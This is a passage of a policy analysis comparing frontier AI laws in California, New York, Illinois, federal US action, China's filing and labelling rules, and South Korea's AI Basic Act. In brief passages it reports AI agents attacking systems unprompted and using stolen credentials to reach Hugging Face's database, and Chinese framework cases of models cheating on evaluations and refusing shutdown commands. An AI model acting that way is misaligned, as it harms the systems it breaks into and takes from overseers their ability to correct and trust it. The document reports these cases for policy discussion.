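People who disagree about much else in AI policy support this approach. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn voluntary corporate commitments into something that outsiders can evaluate and enforce. The law does this mainly by requiring companies to comply with their frameworks, so a company that promises to run a test and skips it breaks the law. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith.

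Critics think SB 53 relies too much on trust and too little on verification. Stanford Law School concluded that the law "merely provides disclosure of intentions", when controlling catastrophic risk would take demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law contains no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

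The Carnegie report, which defends the law, identifies gaps too. Ziosi and her co-authors say that California needs to:

- strengthen the organisations and methods available for evaluating models
- make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government
- prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems fully automate the research that produces their successors

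The state also has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. Sorting them is hard because an office that deals with fires and earthquakes has to judge which reports about model behaviour are urgent. Few people seem able to do this work, judging by where the report's contributors have gone. One of its writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser to the project has joined OpenAI.

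### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California adopted SB 53, and the original version differed considerably from California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amended act has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53, and IAPP's *The new frontier* calls the result a "remarkably rapid example of the Sacramento Effect", after California's capital. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, 2026).

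Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, describe the remaining differences as "minor but meaningful". New York shortens the ordinary deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. It also gives a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, the authority to make rules, so New York can fill in details without passing another law. However, the amended act omits the original's whistleblower protections, an omission CSIS calls a missed opportunity.

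Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices every year, starting in 2028. No other US jurisdiction requires this, according to Dunne (2026) in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
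|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Signed 6 July 2026 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Deadline if there is an imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used outside evaluators | Optional, with a similar disclosure | Required every year from 2028 |
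| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

### How mandatory evaluation was lost and partly recovered

California and New York both considered requiring outside evaluation but dropped the idea. New York's original RAISE bill contained the requirement, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition. California's SB 53 began without the requirement; legislators added it in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. CSIS takes this as evidence that such provisions are fragile when industry opposes them. A similar provision in a Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, could still be removed.

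In 2026 California turned to regulating the auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes two laws that Newsom signed on 9 September. Under AB 1405, anyone who offers an audit of an AI system's compliance with state law must register with the state from 1 January 2029. Auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. They may not accept work if a financial or other interest would impair their objectivity, evaluate their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. SB 813 sets up a voluntary higher tier, in which the state accredits "independent verification organizations".

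Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor, though an audit may reduce a company's legal liability if its system causes harm. California thus regulates auditors without requiring developers to hire them, while Illinois does require developers to hire them.

Registration will not remove the main conflict of interest. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, pointed out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. An evaluator that wants another contract has a reason to be lenient. The 12-month rule keeps former insiders off an audit, but the company still pays for its own audit.

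On 18 September Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year and asked experts for stronger measures. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) sets out their recommendations, which he published on 18 November. Under these recommendations, the state rather than companies would set baseline standards, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement.

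If the legislature adopted all of this, California would move well beyond disclosure and revive the shutdown idea from the bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier. But Wiblin, who supports the plan, stresses in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of it is law. The legislature was due to return on 7 December. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has pledged to follow through, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. About three in four Californians said in a Carnegie survey in the spring that the government should require testing of advanced models, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

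### Federal action without a federal statute

President Trump's administration has opposed most state regulation of AI since 2025. An early attempt to block such regulation by statute failed on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

The president then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Attorney General to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, sought comment on a proposed statement that laws like Colorado's AI Act are invalid where they conflict with a federal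 regulatory scheme. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no authority to override state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

No court had settled that argument by the end of November. In May, Colorado replaced its AI Act with a version based on notices while suits from xAI and the Justice Department were pending. The suits may have influenced the change, but the timing does not prove it. EPIC complained that the new version removed many important safety and testing requirements.

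The administration became more interested in safety after April 2026, when Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reportedly able to find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the government was studying an order to ensure that companies had proved such models safe before release. The June order created only a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. According to CSIS, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, has pre-release testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies can decline to sign, and the public doesn't automatically see the test results.

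After the summer's security incidents, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a broader pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Like the Illinois law, the accord relies on outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no one can enforce it in court.

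### The bills in Congress

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Its frontier-model provisions "closely track" the state laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would also give CAISI $100 million a year, put it in charge of transparency and incident reporting, and let it run a system of independent audits, according to the Institute for Law & AI. In exchange, ArcaMax reported, the draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years.

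OpenAI proposed a similar bargain the same week. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the company's plan for "reverse federalism", under which Congress would write the California, New York and Illinois rules into federal law and bar states from adding their own.

On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which applies only to developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations. As introduced, it would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. It would not affect state rules on the use of AI, the protection of minors or the state's own purchasing.

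The midterm elections in November then gave Democrats control of both houses from January 2027. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", meaning that federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in place. She has not released the full text. It isn't clear who would decide whether a state law is stronger. A state might, for example, have a shorter reporting deadline than the federal one but a narrower definition of an incident.

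According to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules*, Congress is now far less likely to override state AI laws. A new federal safety law will also be hard to enact, since most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump can veto them. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Committees can act sooner. Democratic leaders in the House have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, and will have subpoena power from January.

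### For and against pre-emption

The industry's argument for pre-emption (federal law overriding state law) is mostly about cost. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says companies need one standard for all 50 states. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports his example of online-safety laws that require a company to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data it could use to do so. He adds that such conflicts are hardest on small businesses. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its chief economist estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption he assumes would follow.

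Others object to a few states setting policy for the whole country. In *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, Frazier and Thierer argue that California, Colorado, Illinois and New York are imposing costly rules on other states and endangering US leadership in AI. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the veto is an opportunity because it will push Congress towards light rules that address the main concerns without holding back innovation.

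Some Republicans also oppose pre-emption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, says the states acted because Congress had not, and that their experiments give federal lawmakers examples to build on. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud with the states. He said of a three-year ban on new state rules, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." EPIC's Alan Butler accepts that a federal law could bring consistency, provided Congress matches the strongest state protections.

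The cost argument is stronger for AI rules in general than for rules on frontier models. Companies that operate nationwide may well face conflicting state laws on privacy or age checks. But the main duties on frontier developers are now much the same in California, New York and Illinois, and under SB 53 and the RAISE Act the heavier ones apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million. A company that reports within New York's 72 hours can also meet California's deadline. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would therefore remove few existing conflicts. It would mainly stop states from going further, as Newsom's advisers want California to do. Whether that is desirable depends on whether Congress would update its rules in time, and its record so far supports Fiefia. California has accepted the case for a single rulebook within its own borders, since SB 53 overrides local ordinances on catastrophic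 risk adopted since the start of 2025.

### The priorities behind the design

The state laws concentrate on rare, very large disasters. A hiring tool that rejects thousands of qualified applicants falls well outside their definition of catastrophe. California addresses some smaller harms in other statutes, on subjects such as companion chatbots, deepfakes and privacy, and it separately requires generative AI developers to publish documentation about their training data. Legislators wrote the frontier laws for dangers they thought those statutes could miss.

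Their second concern is to protect companies' secrets and keep the burden on them low. SB 53 allows redactions and requires the Office of Emergency Services to limit access to internal-use reports to staff with a specific need to know. The legislature also said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. CSIS observes that the heaviest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice became law. This helps explain why legislators could agree on safety frameworks, which the leading developers were already publishing, but had trouble agreeing on audits.

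Competition with China has shaped federal policy more than it has shaped state law. According to CSIS, the Trump administration has focused on winning the global AI race, particularly against China, and has treated burdensome regulation as an obstacle. California's legislators also had an economic aim, and SB 53 includes plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research and innovation that depends on state funding. The federal government has been more willing to impose mandatory rules when it is concerned about foreign access. In June 2026, the same month it made early testing voluntary, it issued an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

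## China: filing with the state and labelling for the public

Under California's SB 53, a developer can release a new model as soon as it publishes its own account of the risks. China requires more before release but makes less information public. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also regulates what people may post online.

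China has no general AI statute. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, said on 31 July 2026 that it would speed up work on one, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the Beijing law firm Merits & Tree. For now, companies' duties come from narrower rules, most of which the CAC issued alone or with other ministries. University of Turku's *One Technology, Three Regulatory Paths* quotes a description of this approach as "small steps and targeted cuts".

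### A series of narrow rules

The first rules, which took effect in March 2022, cover recommendation algorithms, the software that selects videos, ranks search results or assigns work. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a survey by the law firm Han Kun, explains that a provider whose algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people must assess its security and file it with the CAC. All providers must explain the basic logic of their recommendations to users and let them turn off personalised recommendations. They may not use a customer's shopping habits to charge unreasonably different prices.

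The company files through a CAC website. It enters its name, the type of algorithm and where it uses the algorithm, and attaches a self-assessment report and a short description that it has written for the public. The CAC publishes an entry with this description in a public registry but does not publish the self-assessment.

In January 2023 the deep synthesis provisions extended filing to software that generates or alters text, voices, music, images and virtual people. They also extended it to model suppliers, so both the company that runs an app and the company that supplies its model must file (Han Kun, 2023).

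The interim measures on generative AI followed in August 2023, months after ChatGPT became popular worldwide. They apply to services offered to the public in China and exclude research that never reaches the public. Providers of services that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the state before release. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), they must show that the model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination, deals fairly in commercial settings, respects individuals' rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable.

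Labelling rules from four agencies took effect in September 2025. The amended Cybersecurity Law followed on 1 January 2026 and, according to the University of Turku, brought AI into national law for the first time. It commits the state to supporting AI research and calls for ethical guidelines and stronger risk assessment. It also raises fines but adds little to what an AI company must disclose.

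In April 2026, ten departments issued a trial guideline that asks organisations working on AI to set up internal ethics committees and links the committees' reviews to algorithm filing. Government departments organise a further expert review of high-risk work, such as systems that can influence public opinion or affect people's emotions. Since 15 July, separate rules have covered human-like services, such as AI companions. Providers may not deliberately blur the line between person and machine, or design a product to replace real relationships, control users psychologically or make them dependent. They also may not pass users' interaction data to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026).

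### One chatbot, from filing to label

Suppose that a company in Beijing has trained its own model and wants to open a chatbot to the public.

The company starts by testing its own AI service. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published the main test in 2024 and has since turned it into a national standard. The 2024 version lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates core socialist values, discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of other people's rights, and inaccuracy in services that need to be reliable, such as medical advice. The company must write at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and test the service on a sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company must also check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand.

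In a separate test of refusals, the chatbot has to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a sample that it should. The second sample must include questions about China's political system, history and culture, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question and has to get it to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

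The company then sends its file to the Beijing cyberspace office. Besides the application form, the file normally contains the security assessment, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, the test questions and a list of blocked keywords. The local office reviews the documents, runs its own tests on the chatbot, and passes the file to the national CAC. By February 2026, filing in Beijing took two months on average, after the city introduced one-to-one guidance for applicants, according to GMT8 Press's *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

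The process is easier for a firm that only connects its app to a model someone else has already filed. The firm registers the app with the local office and doesn't go through national filing.

In practice, filing works as permission rather than notification. Apple received approval for its Apple Intelligence service on iPhones in July 2026 and registered it for tablets and laptops in November. *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026) reported that Apple planned to release the features to Chinese users in December, after training a model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support.

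The Beijing company can launch once it has its filing number. It must display the model's name and filing number prominently in the app or on the product's information page.

The company also has to label what its chatbot produces. The labelling measures and a mandatory technical standard, GB 45438-2025, require two kinds of label. One is visible or audible, such as a line of text beside an answer, a mark on an image or a spoken notice in an audio clip. The other is hidden in the file's metadata and records that AI made the content, who provided the service and a reference number. The company may give a user a copy without the visible label on request, but the user must first accept responsibility for labelling it, and the company must keep a record for at least six months. Social media platforms check uploaded files for the hidden label and add a notice for viewers. EU law also requires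 machine-readable marks, but China's measures give platforms a larger role in checking them.

If the chatbot later produces illegal content, the company must stop the output, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities. The interim measures set no fines. They refer to other laws, and where those don't cover the violation, the authorities can warn the company, criticise it publicly or order it to correct the fault, and can suspend the service if it refuses. Under the amended Cybersecurity Law, an operator that fails to stop prohibited information can be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) in the most serious cases. Like the maximum in SB 53, that is small for a large technology company, which would lose far more if it were shut out of the Chinese market.

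### How the rules are enforced

In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI. Its first targets included unfiled models, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels. By early July, officials had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, closed or restricted more than 26,000 accounts and removed nine open-source datasets, according to CAC figures reproduced by Merits & Tree.

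These totals, which are the regulator's own, count unfiled chatbots and websites with missing labels together, and they don't include the number of companies fined. But they show that the state enforces the filing and labelling rules on a large scale, while in early December the EU's AI Office was still only asking for documents.

Private companies also help the CAC enforce its rules. Huawei now checks apps for a filing number and labels before admitting them to its app store, so an app that fails loses a main route to customers even if no official ever looks at it.

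### What the public can see

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed national filing for 1,245 generative AI services, and local offices had registered 955 apps and functions that use filed models, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The total has grown quickly:

| Date | Services filed nationally | Apps and functions registered locally |
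|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | – |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The first two figures come from Cui (2025), *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, and those for 2025 from MLex (2026), *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*. The August totals come from ABC Color (2026), *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados*, which notes that the count does not equal the number of models or companies, since one company can file several services.

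A rising count shows that the procedure reaches more of the market, but not that the services are safe. The CAC's announcement includes neither test scores nor the number of rejected applications, so outsiders cannot tell how hard the assessment is to pass.

Chatbot users in China see the AI label, the model's name and its filing number, and anyone can look up the registry entry. Only the company and the state see the self-assessment, the test questions and results, and the blocked keywords. Users in China therefore get more notice than most that they are dealing with AI, but very little information about how well it works.

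The interim measures require a company to explain the source, size and type of its training data if the authorities ask. Unlike in the EU, the company does not have to publish a summary of that data, so a novelist who suspects that it trained its chatbot on her books has no document to consult.

### Answering to a regulator that controls content

Chinese chatbot providers are highly accountable. The authorities see the evidence before launch, can test the system themselves, and can keep it off the market. Neither California nor the EU tests every chatbot before release.

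The July rules also bar providers of human-like services from using the machine's "autonomous behaviour" to dilute their responsibility for harm from causes such as data leaks, faulty algorithms or misleading advertising. That principle could matter well beyond AI companions, since the summer's attacks in the West were carried out largely by agents that nobody had told to attack.

The difficulty is that companies answer for political content as well as safety. The CAC and the office of the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission are one organisation with two names, and its website carries both. The same officials decide what a chatbot may say, judge whether it complies, and announce its filing to the public. If a chatbot declines a question, the user cannot tell whether the answer would have been dangerous, politically unwelcome or unreliable. The *HRIC Digital Rights Report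 July 2026* (2026), by the campaign group Human Rights in China, finds that political requirements are increasingly part of the design and operation of AI systems.

Secrecy also protects the regulator from scrutiny. Companies in China are accountable to the CAC, which is not accountable to users. Few people outside the state can ask whether it tested a model properly, or whether it focused on political answers and neglected faulty medical ones. California keeps incident reports confidential too, but outside researchers there can criticise the law or ask legislators why nobody has acted.

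The interim measures also exempt research that does not reach the public, so in a case like the Hugging Face attack, a company testing an unreleased agent would not have had to file it. General cybersecurity rules would still apply, and since November 2025 network operators have had to report serious incidents on their networks, in most cases within four hours. But those rules were written for breached networks, and they may not cover a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's system any better than California's rules did.

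### Loss of control in the national safety framework

The AI Safety Governance Framework sets out China's official thinking about the most severe risks. TC260 published version 1.0 in 2024 and version 2.0 in 2025. It released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, after drafting it with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

Each version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework has covered in more depth what AI systems might do on their own. Version 1.0 divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those from its use. Version 2.0 added principles for grading risks by severity (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). Sheehan and Singer saw growing concern in that version about loss of control over AI and about the abuse of open-source models, whose weights anyone can download (*How China Views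 AI Risks and What to do About Them*, 2025).

Version 3.0 treats AI agents and robots as separate categories of risk. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, reports that this version analyses cases in which models cheated on evaluations or refused commands to shut down. Version 3.0 recommends giving every agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs, and having a person approve high-risk actions. It also recommends that operators cancel a retired agent's credentials and end any processes still running. Several of these measures would have been useful in July, when OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials to reach Hugging Face's database.

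The framework also includes risks that American lawmakers leave out of their frontier bills, such as threats to the state's ideological security, "cognitive warfare", and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of technology. OhmyNews concludes that Washington worries about technology escaping human control, while Beijing worries about it escaping the order of state and society. This is a fair description of the difference in breadth, but it oversimplifies, because version 3.0 also covers loss of human control.

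None of this binds developers. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* called version 1.0 a governance "toolbox" rather than hard law, and ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) describes version 3.0 as a set of recommendations. Recommendations become binding only when a regulator writes them into a measure or a mandatory standard. China's standard on AI agent identity, GB/Z 185-2026, is not binding, because the code "GB/Z" marks a guidance document.

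Chinese recommendations sometimes become rules, however. TC260's test for chatbots began as a technical document and is now a national standard that companies follow when they file. Pre-release testing for loss of control could become a rule in the same way, since the 2023 measures already let the government check models before release. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* describes those measures as a foundation for emergency preparedness. But the current check covers what a chatbot says, so a model could pass all 31 parts without anyone testing whether it would resist being switched off.

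Officials also disagree about urgency. The Foreign Ministry said in September that China must strengthen safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", and Beijing has proposed international rules for AI agents. But the newsletter AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term, an assessment that the events of 2026 may change.

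### What developers publish about severe risk

No Chinese rule requires a developer to publish a safety framework like those SB 53 requires, and voluntary disclosure has been limited. In May 2024 Zhipu signed the international commitments from the Seoul AI summit, which included publishing a framework for severe risks. That December, 17 Chinese companies signed a domestic pledge on testing and transparency. DeepSeek's 2025 *Nature* paper on its R1 model included safety tests, mostly of harmful answers, and rated the model without added filters as moderately safe.

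The fullest disclosures have come from elsewhere. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework with warning thresholds and red lines for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and self-replication. The laboratory also tested a range of models and reported that none had crossed a red line. The think tank that gave loss of control a low priority has evaluated coding models too, and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Such results are useful to outsiders, who still can't learn from them what a developer knew before it released a particular model, or what it would do if a test went badly.

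In their accounts to the CAC's campaign, companies mainly discussed content. Zhipu described a system for moderating text and images, and DeepSeek described checks for abnormal training data. MiniMax came closer to addressing severe risk, reporting that it blocks attempts to write viruses and phishing software.

This gap in the rules matters more as Chinese models improve. Prabhakar and colleagues report that independent assessments in mid-2026 placed the leading Chinese systems about three to eight months behind the strongest closed US models. Many of the Chinese systems are also open. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July with 2.8 trillion parameters, making it the largest open-source model at the time. Filing covers Moonshot's own chatbot in China, but not a copy that someone downloads and runs in another country with the safeguards removed. A published risk assessment would be the main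 protection for people there.

### Social stability or consumer protection

Many observers see the regime mainly as a means of keeping social and political order. The filing requirement supports this view, since it applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people. So does a recent article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, summarised in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*. He lists six risks from AI, and loss of control is not among them. Political security comes first, with hostile forces using deepfakes and armies of automated accounts to spread rumours. Cyberattacks come second, and he cites Anthropic's Mythos as evidence of how fast they are advancing.

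There is also substantial evidence that the rules serve to protect consumers. The 2022 rules ban unfair price differences and require special modes for children and services suited to older people. The rules on human-like services forbid companies from exploiting a user's illness or age to push unreasonable purchases. In February 2026 the market regulator publicised five cases of unfair competition in AI, including action against people who set up counterfeit DeepSeek websites. Labels help censors trace rumours, but they are equally useful to pensioners who receive cloned voice messages.

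The two aims overlap for most chatbots, but not for every AI system. A bank's credit model or an employer's hiring software can seriously harm an individual but rarely influences public opinion, and a system that a company uses only internally is not a service to the public. Such systems generally need no filing under the 2023 measures. The EU lists both credit models and hiring software as high-risk, although it has postponed the duties until December 2027. In China, a companion chatbot with a few thousand users has to meet detailed rules, while an applicant rejected by a machine has to rely on more general law, including the right under the country's data-protection statute to ask for an explanation of an automated decision.

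## South Korea and Japan: a binding law and a law without penalties

South Korea's AI Basic Act, also translated as the AI Framework Act, took effect on 22 January 2026 and puts enforceable duties on companies. It covers hiring and credit, which China's filing rules mostly leave out. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 applies to businesses that develop or use AI, but carries no penalties.

Both governments want a strong domestic AI industry. Under its AI action plan for 2026 to 2028, South Korea aims to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Japan aims to become the "friendliest country" in which to develop and use AI, according to the government's outline of its Act on the Japanese Law Translation website.

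### What the Korean Act is for

South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into one Act and passed it on 26 December 2024 with large majorities from both sides, during the crisis that followed President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law. Choi's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* calls it the world's second comprehensive AI law, after the EU's.

Article 1 of South Korea's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* aims both to protect human rights and dignity and to strengthen national competitiveness (translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, 2025). Yang Seung-yeop, writing for the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs, sees a mixture of the European concern for rights and the American concern for industry, with somewhat more weight on industry. The list of articles published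 by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (KLRI, 2026) supports his reading. Seventeen articles deal with developing AI technology and the AI industry, and ten with ethics and trust. The three articles lawmakers have added since 2024 all promote AI, for example by helping to pay for its use.

The Act puts duties on two types of business. The first develops AI and provides it to others. The law firm Shin & Kim gives Naver, the Korean internet company, and OpenAI as examples. The second builds products or services on someone else's AI, as the Korean start-up Wrtn Technologies does with its writing tool. A person who makes a video with OpenAI's Sora and publishes it counts as a user under the Act and has no labelling duty.

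The law firm Cooley points out that these categories do not match the EU's providers and deployers. The difference matters in hiring, because an employer that buys software to screen its own applicants offers no AI product to anyone, so it seems to be a user too. The main duties would then fall on the software's supplier, which has no dealings with the applicants.

### Notices and duties for high-impact systems

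Under the transparency duties in Article 31, a company that offers a product based on generative or high-impact AI must tell users in advance. It must also label the output of generative AI, and give clear notice when generated sound, images or video are hard to distinguish from the real thing. The draft enforcement decree, the government's detailed rules under the Act, let companies put the advance notice on the product or in a contract, manual or terms of use. A company could therefore meet the advance notice requirement with a sentence in the terms of use, which few customers read.

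High-impact AI is AI that could significantly affect human life, safety or fundamental rights, and that operates in one of these areas:

- energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities
- health care and medical devices
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests
- decisions with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, such as hiring and loans
- transport
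- decisions by public bodies that affect the public
- the assessment of pupils, from nursery to secondary school
- any further area that the president adds by decree

A business must work out for itself whether its system qualifies, but it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces the Act, if it is unsure. According to Asia Business Daily, the draft decree gave the ministry 30 days to answer. The ministry would consider the area of use, the severity of the risk and the possible harm to rights.

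Under Article 34, a business that provides high-impact AI must manage its risks, protect users and arrange for human supervision. It must also prepare a way to explain the system's results, including the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data. It must keep records of these measures, and the draft decree required it to publish their key points, except for trade secrets. South Korea's rules for hiring and credit systems apply almost two years earlier than the EU's.

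South Korea's Act only requires businesses to make an effort to assess how a high-impact system could affect fundamental rights, whereas Article 27 of the EU AI Act will make the assessment compulsory for some deployers.

### Very large models, and the puzzle of Article 30

Article 32 sets safety duties for the largest models. A developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a system for managing them, and send the results to the minister. According to the Korean news site Digital Today, the decree applies these duties only to a system that meets three conditions together:

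1. Its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it.
2. It uses state-of-the-art technology.
3. It could broadly and seriously affect people's fundamental rights.

The compute threshold is the same as California's, and by outside estimates very few models have passed it. The second condition narrows the group further over time, because a model that was state of the art in 2025 may not be in 2027.

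Article 30, on verification and certification, appears to offer support rather than impose a duty to have AI evaluated before release. Its heading in the official English version is "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", whereas the headings of Articles 31 and 32 both begin with "Obligation". DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* also describes this part of the Act as support for organisations that verify and certify themselves. This reading is consistent with Schwab and colleagues' conclusion that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer.

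Article 30 therefore does not oblige a model developer to undergo evaluation, and Schwab and colleagues are right about outside testing. Their conclusion needs one qualification, because Article 32 requires the largest developers to assess their own risks and report to the minister. The Act does not require an independent evaluator to check these assessments.

### Foreign companies, inspections and fines

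The Act also covers activities abroad that affect the Korean market or Korean users. A foreign AI business with no office in South Korea must appoint a local representative if it passes any one of three thresholds:

- total revenue above 1 trillion won (about $680 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services above 10 billion won (about $6.8 million) in the previous year
- more than 1 million daily users in South Korea, on average, over the last three months of the previous year

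The representative answers the ministry's questions and handles safety reports, so officials have someone within reach of Korean law even when the company is in San Francisco.

The minister can inspect a business, order it to correct a breach, and suspend a service that threatens safety. The fines are small, at most 30 million won (about $21,000), which is 0.003% of the annual revenue of a company that only just passes the first threshold. Cooley lists four grounds for a fine: not notifying users, not appointing a representative, disobeying a corrective order, and refusing an inspection. Choi's list leaves out refusing an inspection, so on his reading a company that turned inspectors away would risk a fine only if it also ignored a corrective order.

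No company faces a fine for now, because in November 2025 the Ministry of Science and ICT promised a grace period of at least one year, during which it would help companies comply. Fines will therefore begin in late January 2027 at the earliest.

### What lawmakers have changed, and what they may change

The National Assembly passed the first large amendment to the Act on 30 December 2025, before the Act had taken effect. It dealt mostly with promoting AI, including through measures on research institutes, start-ups, specialists and public-sector demand. Part of the amendment took effect on 22 January 2026, and the government set 21 July for the rest.

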